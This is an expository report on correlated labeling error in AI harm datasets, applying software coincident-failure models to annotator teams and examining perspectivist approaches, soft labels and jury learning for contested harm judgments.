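# Correlated labeling error when the harm label is contested

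## What do models of coincident failure measure, and where do they assume a correct answer?

Correlated labeling error is the tendency of separate annotators or models to mislabel the same items. It makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose two annotators each mislabel one reply in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one reply in four hundred. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will be wrong on one in twenty, and comparing their labels will reveal none of the errors while creating false confidence.

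Models of coincident failure come from software engineering. In the 1970s engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, and in the 1980s they worked out why this was too optimistic. Their models assume that someone can tell, for every input, whether a program's output is correct. Many judgments about harm have no agreed rule for deciding that. Informed and careful people disagree, for defensible reasons, about whether a frank reply about drug doses or a joke about a religion is unsafe. This report calls such replies contested items. We need to know what the models measure on ordinary items before we can judge how useful they are on contested ones.

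### From program versions to labeling teams

N-version software is a set of programs that separate teams write to the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and a vote or some other rule picks the output. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, credit the proposal to Chen and Avizienis, who wanted a software counterpart to spare parts in hardware. Spare parts work because two parts rarely wear out at the same time, but copies of a program all have the same bugs, so the spares have to be different programs. The idea is much older than software, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two human computers for one calculation.

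That makes the step to human annotators fairly short:

| In software | In safety data |
|---|---|
| An input, x | An item: one prompt, reply or image that needs a label, harmful or not harmful |
| A version | A labeling team: a group of annotators, or a model, that labels items separately from other teams |
| A failure on x | A wrong label on x |
| A coincident failure | Two or more teams giving a wrong label to the same item |

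Developers use harm labels to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to build filters that screen prompts and replies. They also treat these labels as the correct answers when they measure how often a model behaves safely.

The versions in these models don't have to be code. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, lists uses of the same framework in security, database management and computer-aided detection in medicine. Coincident failures are harder to detect in labeling, though, when there are only two labels. Two programs that fail on the same input may produce different wrong outputs, which a simple comparison will catch. But two teams that both choose the wrong label always choose the same one, so comparing their labels will never expose a coincident failure.

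### Why separate teams fail together

The basic model is in a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). For a given software version, a score function, v(x), equals 1 if the version gives an incorrect output on input x and 0 if the output is correct. A usage distribution, Q, gives the probability that each input (strictly, each set of inputs) occurs in use. The version's failure rate is the average of v(x) over the inputs, weighted by their probabilities under Q.

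The central quantity is the difficulty function, θ(x), the probability that a version drawn at random from all those that teams might have written fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors; it was later named "difficulty". For safety data, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn labeling team gets item x wrong, and Q is the mix of items in the dataset or in live traffic.

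Now draw two teams from the population, separately and at random. Hold the item fixed for a moment. Each team gets it wrong with probability θ(x), and since nothing connects the two draws, both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². Then let the item vary as well and average over Q:

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. The term E[θ]² is the average error rate squared, which is the joint failure rate predicted by assuming that the teams err independently. The term Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across items. It can't be negative, so in this model the independence assumption never overstates joint failure and nearly always understates it.

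Equality holds only when the variance is zero, which means that every item is equally difficult, except perhaps for items that never turn up. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Independence depends only on whether θ varies across items, not on whether it is high or low.

Here is a made-up case. On 90% of the items θ is 0.01, so almost every team gets them right. On the other 10% θ is 0.5, so a team might as well toss a coin. The average error rate is

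0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

Squaring it gives the prediction under independence, about 0.0035. The actual probability that two teams are both wrong is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251,

which is about seven times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the hard tenth.

The two teams have not copied from each other, so on any given item, a mistake by the first team does not change the chance that the second is wrong. But if we know only that the first team got some item wrong, and not which one, the item is very likely to be hard, because 85% of a team's mistakes in this example fall on the hard items. The chance that the second team is also wrong on that item therefore rises from 5.9% to about 43%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives an example from aviation. The inputs to a flight-control program during a landing in severe wind shear are harder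 for every team to program for than those during level flight in good weather.

The joint failure rate depends on the mix of items as well as on the teams. If hard items make up 20% of the dataset instead of 10%, the rate doubles to about 0.05, even if the teams work exactly as before. The rate is therefore specific to a population of teams and a distribution of items, and nobody can apply it to a new stream of prompts without checking what the stream contains.

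Adding more teams and taking a majority vote helps less than the independence formula predicts. With three teams in the original example, the formula predicts a wrong majority on 1.0% of items, but the model gives 5.0%, hardly better than the 5.9% of a single team. More teams won't push it below 5%, because the majority is still wrong on half of the hard items. Eckhardt and Lee also noticed that on inputs where θ is above 0.5, most versions fail, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. If θ on the hard tenth rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a vote of three teams still beats one team slightly (6.5% wrong against 6.9%), but a vote of seven is worse than one team, and very large votes are wrong on the entire hard tenth.

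These examples use invented difficulties, and so did Eckhardt and Lee, who had no data from which to estimate θ. The experimental evidence came a year later. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written to one specification, for a missile-defense decision, and ran them on a million test cases. As Littlewood and colleagues report, simultaneous failures were far more common than independence allows. (Redundancy still paid. Systems of three versions with a vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.)

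Ron and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They admitted 48 programs to the million-case test, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of the cases, where independence predicted about 115. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The experiment used a single specification, and a different run of the agents would give different counts, but chance is unlikely to explain an excess this large.

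### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an average over pairs of teams, so two particular teams may behave differently. By luck, their blind spots may not overlap at all. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. If the two teams have average error rates p₁ and p₂, their joint error rate is p₁p₂ + Cov(v₁, v₂), where the covariance can be positive or negative. Finding the covariance requires checking both teams' labels on the same items.

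The assumption that the teams are separate draws is also stronger than it sounds. Salako lists the usual doubts about it in software: developers share textbooks and an education, teams hear about each other's work indirectly, and one manager sends the same corrections to everybody. The equivalents for annotators are shared guidelines, training and supervisors. The model can account for some of this. If every team in the population has the same training, its effects are already part of θ. But a memo that reaches only the two teams at hand makes their labels dependent even on a fixed item, so the step from θ(x) to θ(x)² no longer holds.

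*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that human teams writing programs were separate because they belonged to different groups, whereas with language models one can vary only settings such as the model, the programming language and the prompt. Researchers therefore need to measure whether different settings amount to different teams.

Human annotators also differ from the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model in that a person may label the same reply differently on different days. In the model, a program that fails on an input always fails on it, and the only uncertainty is which program one gets. Littlewood worked out the inconsistent case for pumps, which may start one day and not the next under the same conditions. That work extended a hardware model that Hughes published in 1987 and arrived at Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The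 result requires only that one pump's failures are independent of the other's once the conditions are given. So inconsistency within a team does not prevent the model from being applied to annotators.

### Teams that find different items hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams come from one population and share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting the versions come from different methodologies, meaning different constraints on how a team works. In software, these might be different programming languages or testing methods. In labeling, they might be different guidelines or training, annotators from different countries, or humans for one team and a model for the other.

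Each methodology has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a fixed item the two teams still err independently, so both are wrong with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaged over the items this becomes

P(both wrong) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

When θA and θB are the same function, their covariance is the variance, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of a dataset's prompts are about medicine and half are about weapons. Teams using methodology A mislabel 20% of the medical prompts and no others, while teams using methodology B mislabel 20% of the weapons prompts and no others. Each team has an average error rate of 10%, so if errors were independent, a team using A and a team using B would both be wrong on 1% of items. The true rate is 0 because there is no item that both can mislabel. The covariance is −0.01, which exactly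 cancels the product of the two error rates. Two teams that both used methodology A would be wrong together on 2% of items.

This is a strong argument for choosing teams that differ in what they find hard, but it gives little support for claiming that the chosen teams do differ in this way. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and thought it might turn out to be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity." The one negative value they mention comes from what they call a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They also warn against accepting lower quality to make teams more different. If B's teams are much worse than A's overall, an A team and a B team can be wrong together more often than two A teams.

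In a recent experiment, Ron and colleagues compared programs from different coding agents and found 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so different vendors and models had led to the same bug. Anyone who plans to use two language models as two labeling teams should expect to need evidence that their mistakes differ, beyond the fact that the models come from different vendors.

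### Where the correct answer comes in

All of this depends on v(x), which presupposes a judgment about whether an output is correct. Eckhardt and Lee introduce it with the words "Suppose we are told" that a component gives incorrect output on some inputs and correct output on the rest. They don't ask who decides which outputs are correct. That is a reasonable starting point for a model of redundancy, but it means the model assumes correct answers before it introduces any probability.

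For labels the dependence is easy to write down. Call a rule that assigns every item its correct label an oracle, and call the label it assigns the reference label. Then v(x) is 1 exactly when a team's label differs from the reference label. The difficulty θ(x) is the average of v(x) over teams. The mean error rate, the variance and the joint failure rate are averages built from θ, and the covariance compares two such functions. None of them can be computed from the teams' labels without the reference labels. If somebody reverses the reference label on one item, θ(x) for that item turns into 1 − θ(x), although no team has changed its mind. (What becomes of the formulas when several oracles are defensible is a separate problem.)

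Software researchers acknowledge, though briefly, that their models assume a correct answer. Littlewood and colleagues write that deciding whether a program's output counts as a failure is "clearly not a trivial exercise", and they leave the question outside their scope. They add that the decision typically requires a specification complete enough to determine, for every possible input, whether the output is acceptable. Salako makes the assumption explicit. The score function needs a prior notion of correctness, so he postulates an oracle that can always determine whether a version has failed, even if only long after the event. He distinguishes the oracle from the written specification because the specification may contain errors, and a program that faithfully implements an error should count as failing.

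The assumption that a correct answer exists is plausible for a nuclear shutdown system, because the reactor either was in a dangerous state or wasn't, and engineers can usually establish which. Later events may never settle whether a contested reply about religion was harmful, because the disagreement may not be about a hidden fact.

Experimenters use another program in place of the oracle. Knight and Leveson compared their 27 versions with a program that they presumed correct. Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program in Python, checked it with 82 tests, and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits differed from the reference. Most of the faults they then traced were plain mistakes. For example, to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is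 wrong under any reading of the specification.

A smaller group of failures is harder to classify. The specification was ambiguous about whether to test an angle by measuring the interior angle or the complementary one, going the other way round. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification called for comparing numbers with a small tolerance, which makes the methods give different answers in very close cases. The reference program used the interior angle. Some programs written with one of Google's Gemini models used the other angle, and the experiment recorded failures for them.

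Those failures were counted the same way as the misdrawn circles, since v(x) has no third value for an output that differs from the reference but is defensible. Such cases were a minor part of the total in the missile-defense program, so the main finding hardly depends on them. In a dataset of contested harm labels, they may not be minor. Suppose 60% of careful teams call a joke harmless and the reference label is "harmful". The model then sets θ at 0.6 and counts the item as one on which most teams fail together, and adding more voters makes the majority more likely to fail. These results would be the same if the reference label were wrong.

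## How did software engineers handle programs with no single correct output?

Software engineers had trouble finding correct answers to test programs against long before anyone applied their models to labels. Even in the best-known experiment on coincident failure, the researchers had to work hard to give each test case one right answer.

### How Knight and Leveson decided what counted as a failure

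Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1986 experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 missile-defense programs. Each program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier group had found the specification for the same problem ambiguous, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. Students emailed questions, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. The earlier group had also found that programs calculating the same quantity in a different order could get slightly different numbers, making it look as if one of them had failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students the same function for comparing real numbers.

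Knight and Leveson presumed that a 28th version, which they called the gold program, was correct. It had already run several million test cases in the earlier experiment. A program failed a test case if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's, or if it hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. Only one of the 241 results, the launch decision, was a true output. The other 240 were intermediate results that the specification required, so a program could make the right launch decision and still fail the case.

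The programs were very good by this standard. Six of them never failed in a million cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But as many as eight programs failed at once on some cases. If failures were independent, two or more programs should have failed together on 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. A NASA-led group later also rejected independence, using a different set of 20 programs.

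Many of the faults behind these coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such faults.

Knight and Leveson thought it possible, but very unlikely, that all 28 programs, including the gold program, had a fault in common, and they correctly pointed out that this would only strengthen their conclusion. For labels, the more worrying case is that the gold program is wrong and several of the others are right, because the experiment then records a coincident failure that never happened. The gold program's long testing history makes this unlikely to explain much of the excess coincident failures, but few harm datasets have reference labels with a history like that.

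### Versions that disagree although none is faulty

A shared comparison function makes numerical disagreements rarer but does not rule them out. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that no one can guarantee that programs will make the same decisions if they decide by comparing the results of finite-precision calculations.

In an invented example, a program has to raise an alarm when the average of three pressure readings is at least 6.67, and the computer keeps three significant digits after each operation. Version A adds the readings and divides the total by 3. Version B divides each reading by 3 and adds the results. Both are correct ways to take an average.

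Suppose the readings are 6.67, 6.67 and 6.66. In version A, the first two add up to 13.34, which the computer stores as 13.3. Adding 6.66 gives 19.96, stored as 20.0, and a third of that rounds to 6.67, so version A raises the alarm. In version B, each reading divided by 3 rounds to 2.22. The three results add up to 6.66, so version B doesn't raise the alarm.

| Readings | Exact average | Version A | Version B |
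|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67, 6.67, 6.66 | 6.667 (no alarm) | 6.67 (alarm) | 6.66 (no alarm) |
| 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 6.67 (alarm) | 6.67 (alarm) | 6.66 (no alarm) |

Version B is right on the first set of readings and version A on the second, although neither version's calculated average has changed. The only mistake either programmer could be said to have made is using a computer with limited precision.

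A tolerance that counts any average within 0.01 of the threshold as reaching it would make both versions raise the alarm on both sets, but it would only move the cutoff to 6.66. With readings of 6.64, 6.64 and 6.66, version A gets 6.67 and version B gets 6.64, so they disagree again.

Real computers keep around sixteen digits, so this happens much less often than in the example, but it still happens. The database company KX's documentation shows that adding the same ten million small numbers gives 4999.9995000000017 in one order and 4999.9994999999635 in another. The exact total is 4999.9995, so a program that checks whether the total has reached 4999.9995 will take different branches depending on the order of addition, and the versions may then do completely different things. Ron and colleagues also gave their coding agents a shared comparison function, but the dispute over interior and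 complementary angles still arose.

As Brilliant and colleagues point out, a set of programs may then be unable to reach a consensus even when none of them has failed. One critic of the 1986 experiment argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no output is also a failure, because otherwise one could make any program as reliable as one liked by having it abort on every run. On their definition, a system can fail for lack of consensus even when every version in it is correct. Their reply also applies to a dataset that looks reliable because its makers discarded every item on which the annotators disagreed.

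### Voting when several outputs are correct

Some problems have multiple correct results even in exact arithmetic. A program that finds a root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can correctly return 2 or 3. A voter, the component that picks one of the versions' outputs, has to handle correct outputs that differ.

For rounding differences, arc42's *N-version redundancy* recommends tolerance bands, which count two outputs as agreeing if they are close enough. This can make it unclear which outputs to group together. With a tolerance of 0.1, an output of 1.1 agrees with both 1.0 and 1.2, but those two don't agree with each other. Tolerance bands also don't help with the two roots, 2 and 3, because a band wide enough to match them would also accept wrong answers between them. Averaging the roots gives 2.5, which isn't a root, and taking the median gives the same wrong answer if a faulty third version returns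 2.5.

Laura Pullum, a specialist in fault-tolerant software, designed a two-pass voter for programs with multiple correct results. If the outputs disagree the first time, the system rewrites the inputs in an equivalent form and runs the versions again before it chooses. Rewriting can move a program off the exact values that make it fail. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a pilot study that tried this on faults from the 1986 programs, moving the radar points very slightly and rerunning the program after a failure. This eliminated the effects of several faults but hardly helped with one. Rerunning is therefore a useful check, but an output that passes it may still be wrong.

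Where possible, it is better to test each output against the requirement than against the other outputs. Substituting 2 or 3 into the equation gives 0, while substituting 2.5 gives −0.25. Engineers call this an acceptance test. A problem with several correct outputs can therefore still have an oracle, as long as the oracle accepts a set of outputs rather than a single one. The test works here because the equation defines what a root is and checking a root takes seconds.

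### Testing without an oracle

Many programs produce output that testers can't easily check. Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Scientific programs are often like this because people write them to find answers they don't already have. One substitute is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately to the same specification so that testers can compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, testers need to investigate why.

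Running versions against each other in this way is called back-to-back testing, or comparison testing. It takes little human effort, because a computer can generate the inputs and compare the outputs, and people need to look only at the mismatches. Knight and Susan Brilliant reviewed its early uses. The developers of one reactor protection system tried it after finishing all their other checks, and it found 18 more errors, about 14% of the total. For the Airbus A310's slat and flap system, the developers skipped the separate testing of modules because they thought comparing the two versions would be a more stringent test.

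Comparing the outputs of different versions of a program misses an error when the versions give the same wrong output. Brilliant and Knight's review gives some reason for hope, because faults that always caused failures together were very rare in the 1986 programs. Much more often, two faults caused the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others. Testers can find such faults through the inputs on which only one version fails. Similarly, if two labeling teams share a misreading of their guidelines but apply it unevenly, the items on which only one team applies it may reveal the misreading.

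Resolving every disagreement does not guarantee that few errors remain. Suppose two teams label 1,000 items. Each team mislabels 50, and 20 of those are the same items. Comparing the labels turns up 60 disagreements. Resolving all 60 correctly cuts each team's error rate from 5% to 2%, but both teams are still wrong on the same 20 items, and their labels now agree on everything. Brilliant and Knight make this point against an earlier analysis, which had assumed that versions of a program are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. That may be true at the start of testing, but by the end testers have resolved the disagreements and the identical failures remain.

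Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, added back-to-back testing to the coincident-failure models by letting the versions improve as testers find and remove faults. They couldn't solve the general case, so they worked out the two extremes. If versions that fail together never fail in the same way, back-to-back testing is as good as testing with a perfect oracle. If they always fail in the same way, it improves the individual versions but not the system as a whole, because all the improvement is on inputs where the other version was already right. Two programs with complicated outputs probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but two teams choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful" are at the pessimistic one.

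Popov and Littlewood also acknowledge that whatever judges the outputs, such as an oracle, can be wrong. Most of their results assume a perfect judge. For an imperfect judge, they can only bound the chance that both versions fail. It is at least what it would be after perfect testing and at most what it was before any testing. They describe the upper bound as not very useful, and it holds only if testing never introduces new faults. That is a big assumption to make about labels, because an adjudicator with a mistaken view of drug safety will change some correct labels to wrong ones for both teams, so they can end up with more joint errors than they started with.

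Back-to-back testing can find the 60 disagreements without a judge, but somebody still has to decide who is right on each of them. The usual reasoning also depends on the assumption that if two outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. That assumption holds for the pressure alarm, which has a right answer in exact arithmetic, even though neither programmer is at fault. It doesn't hold for the two roots, and it may not hold for a contested reply about religion.

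### Who can say which outputs are acceptable?

Software engineers can usually ask someone what a program should do. The students in the 1986 experiment could email the researchers. When the two versions of one reactor program disagreed, the engineers went back to the original requirements to find out why. Specifications often set tolerances for real-valued quantities, and a paper by Knight and Paul Ammann treats all values within a tolerance as logically equivalent.

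The owner of the pressure system could likewise decide that an alarm and silence are both acceptable when the exact average is between 6.64 and 6.68. Neither version would then have failed on any of the readings above. Or she could require version A's order of calculation, which would make version B wrong. She can settle the matter without learning anything new about pressure, because the program's job is to do what she needs and she is the one who has to deal with a false alarm.

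Popov and Littlewood note, however, that when one team discovers an ambiguity and all the teams receive the same clarification, their versions become more alike. If the clarification is wrong, every version will fail on the inputs it affects.

A company that trains a language model can also send its annotators a clarification telling them to label every joke about a religion as harmful, and the teams will then agree more. The company certainly has the authority to decide what its annotators write down, but it is much less clear that it has the authority to decide whether a joke is harmful. Believers, comedians and the model's users give different answers, and none of them has agreed to accept the company's ruling.

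## Why do perspectivists reject a single correct label, and what do they use instead?

Perspectivism is the view that differing annotations of the same item can each be valid, so a dataset should keep them all instead of reducing them to one label. It comes from natural language processing, where researchers collecting judgments about irony, offensiveness and hate speech found that careful annotators kept disagreeing. Averaging over enough annotators would remove random errors, so the perspectivist case starts with evidence that people's judgments of harm differ systematically.

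### Do harm judgments vary systematically?

Most labeling projects ask three to five people about each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After they discarded 19 raters who seemed careless, just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Raters in the United States and India rated a second set of 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

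Each of the 350 conversations also has a label from a trust-and-safety expert, which a panel of five experts checked. The expert label differed from the majority label of about a hundred crowd raters on 34% of the conversations. On 30% only the expert called the conversation unsafe, and on 4% only the crowd did. Whichever label is used as the reference, the other counts as wrong on about a third of the conversations. Adding raters is unlikely to settle the matter, because the differences run mostly in one direction. We can't tell from the labels whether the experts recognize dangers that other people miss or apply stricter rules.

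In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for borderline cases. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from completely benign to plainly harmful, and used a search algorithm to pick 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children).

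People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These differences are statistically reliable but small. The traits that Li and colleagues measured explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when they allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. They chose the prompts to provoke disagreement, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary prompts.

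A person's ratings of some prompts predicted their ratings of others better than their traits did. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. So people differ in ways that persist from one prompt to the next, even if those differences are hard to predict from age, sex and politics. Some of this consistency may come from how people use the scale. Someone who gives 70 wherever others give 50 is easy to predict, but may agree with them about which prompts are harmful.

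An annotator's answer also depends on whom they are thinking of. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, with their prompts, and rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
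|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group thought the images more harmful to others than to themselves, but the gap was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for non-white annotators than for white ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that women were reacting to images of women. But when they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between women and men hardly changed.

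The groups are closer together on harm to others. Women and men differ by 0.21 points on harm to themselves and by only 0.08 on harm to others. If a task asks only whether an image is harmful, some annotators will judge harm to themselves and some will judge harm to others, so they may appear to disagree when they don't. One image in the study showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. One annotator remarked that the description made clear it was paint, another said that people without the explanation would take it for blood, and both could easily be right.

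These studies make it hard to dismiss disagreement about harm as random noise, but they don't show that the differing labels are all valid. Systematic judgments can still be wrong, just as a thermometer can always read two degrees too high. If every prompt has a correct label, then Littlewood and Miller's model covers groups with different habits of judgment, treating them as populations of teams with different difficulty functions. Perspectivists therefore need a further argument about what makes a label correct.

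### From crowd truth to perspectivism

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early version of this argument in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" of human annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is a sign of poor work, and that experts label better than a crowd. They proposed treating a split among annotators as information about the item. If a medical sentence leaves it unclear whether a drug causes or relieves a symptom, a split describes the sentence better than either answer alone.

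Barbara Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all hold. She also argued that variation matters when people collect labels, train a model on them and evaluate the model.

Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguished weak perspectivism from strong perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). Suppose ten careful annotators label a joke about a religion, and six choose "harmful". A weak perspectivist collects all ten labels and may study them, but still picks one label, probably "harmful", for training and testing. A strong perspectivist trains the model on all ten labels and grades it by how well it predicts them.

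Weak perspectivism still has an oracle, meaning a single correct label for each item. A model that calls the joke harmless is therefore wrong, and so, by implication, are the four annotators who dissented. The coincident-failure models depend on this oracle, and only strong perspectivism removes it.

### What would make a label for the joke correct?

Whether any of the ten annotators made a mistake depends on what kind of question they were answering.

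There may be one right answer that is hard to find. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch argues that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that even a word like "bald" has an exact boundary, although nobody can know where it lies. If "harmful" works like this, either the six annotators or the four are wrong, though they may have weighed good evidence sensibly. The coincident-failure models then apply to the joke unchanged, because each label is either a failure or not, even if nobody ever finds out which. Keeping all ten labels would still make sense, as evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

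People argue about harm as if there were a right answer, and they sometimes change their minds when they learn a new fact about a drug. But the argument about the joke may continue after everyone agrees on who will hear it and how they will react. Anyone who believes in a single right answer has to explain why careful people don't agree on it. The usual reply is that careful people also disagree about many hard factual questions. That is true, but we can often say what evidence would settle those questions.

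Alternatively, correctness may depend on a standpoint. Philosophers discuss this in terms of what Max Kölbel called faultless disagreement, in a 2004 paper with that title. In such a disagreement, one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. The standard examples are about taste, such as whether coriander is delicious. They are puzzling because one of the two people seems to be mistaken whether the claim is true or false.

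One solution is contextualism, the view that "delicious" means something like "delicious to me". Both people are then right, but they don't disagree, because each is talking about their own taste. This fits two image annotators when one is thinking of herself and the other is thinking of other viewers. It fits the joke less well, because the people who argue about it think they are contradicting each other.

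Kölbel and John MacFarlane prefer to say that both people are considering the same claim, which can be true relative to one standpoint and false relative to another. This keeps the disagreement but makes it harder to see why it is faultless. If Ann considers the joke harmful, Ben's label is false from her standpoint, as MacFarlane accepts in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). At most one of their labels is accurate from any one standpoint. But Ben can say that his label is accurate from his own standpoint and that he broke no rule in giving it. So a relativist can't call all ten labels correct without saying from whose standpoint each one is correct. An annotator who misreads the joke can still give a label that is wrong by his own standards.

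In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) build something like this into a content filter. It stores each user's tolerance for ten kinds of content, such as insults and violence, and adjusts it as the user flags posts or leaves them alone. A decision counts as correct if this user would make it, and they report up to 32% better accuracy than filters that treat everyone alike. They also want the platform to keep some safety standards for everybody, whatever the user's own standpoint. People disagree about whether harm is enough like taste for relativism to be plausible. Someone who dislikes coriander can leave it, but the people a joke targets may have to live with its effects.

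The last possibility is that the question has no determinate answer, because "harmful" isn't precise enough to settle it. Kit Fine developed a theory of such cases in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On his theory, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 1995 that even a moral realist can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer.

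On this view, none of the ten annotators is right or wrong about the joke. If they made a mistake, it was accepting a choice between two labels when the only accurate one was "unsettled". Someone who labels instructions for poisoning a child "not harmful" is still wrong, because every acceptable precise definition of "harmful" covers them. But somebody has to decide which definitions are acceptable, and the people who disagree about the joke may well disagree about that too.

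Perspectivists often don't say whether annotators disagree because the correct answer is hidden, because their standpoints clash, or because the label word is indeterminate. Plank's point that several views can hold at once rules out a single hidden answer for some items, but it is compatible with either of the other two explanations. More data won't distinguish the three, because each can produce a six-to-four split.

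### How models learn from a split label

A model can learn from the joke's ten labels without anyone having settled the philosophy. The simplest method is to train it on the proportions, which researchers call a soft label. Let p(k) be the share of annotators who chose label k, and q(k) the probability that the model gives to that label. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ p(k) ln q(k).

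For the joke, with q as the model's probability for "harmful", this is

L = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

If someone first takes a majority vote, p("harmful") becomes 1 and the loss is just −ln q. The two losses reward different predictions:

| Model's probability for "harmful" | Loss on the 6–4 split | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
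| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives q = 0.6, so the best prediction matches the annotators' split. The majority loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. If the model predicts 0.9, training on the majority label raises that prediction, while training on the split lowers it toward 0.6.

The first loss equals the average loss over ten separate training examples, one for each label, six of which are labeled "harmful". Training on soft labels is therefore the same as training on every individual label instead of taking a majority vote.

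A soft label does not record who gave which label. Suppose annotators also split six to four on a second joke. The same six people may have objected to both jokes, or the two groups may hardly overlap, but the soft labels are identical either way. Soft labels alone therefore can't be used to find out whether annotators' judgments are correlated.

Preserving individual annotators' views requires predicting each annotator's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) used a network with a shared part that reads the text and a small separate output for each annotator. Each output learns only from the items its annotator labeled, but every annotator's labels help train the shared part. Averaging the outputs gives a soft label for a new item. A fully separate model for each annotator would take a lot of computation and often be impractical, according to *Beyond Majority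 Voting* (2026), which models clusters of annotators who tend to agree. Sharing most of the network reduces the computation, though a person who labeled nothing still has no output.

Another approach uses large language models. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put examples of an annotator's past labels into the prompt and asked the model to predict that person's next label. They added up the predictions to make soft labels.

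*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets a system's owner choose whose judgment counts. The owner specifies a jury, such as six people who belong to the religion in the joke and six who don't. The software draws matching people from the annotator pool, predicts how each would label the item and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries so the verdict doesn't depend on which twelve people it happened to draw.

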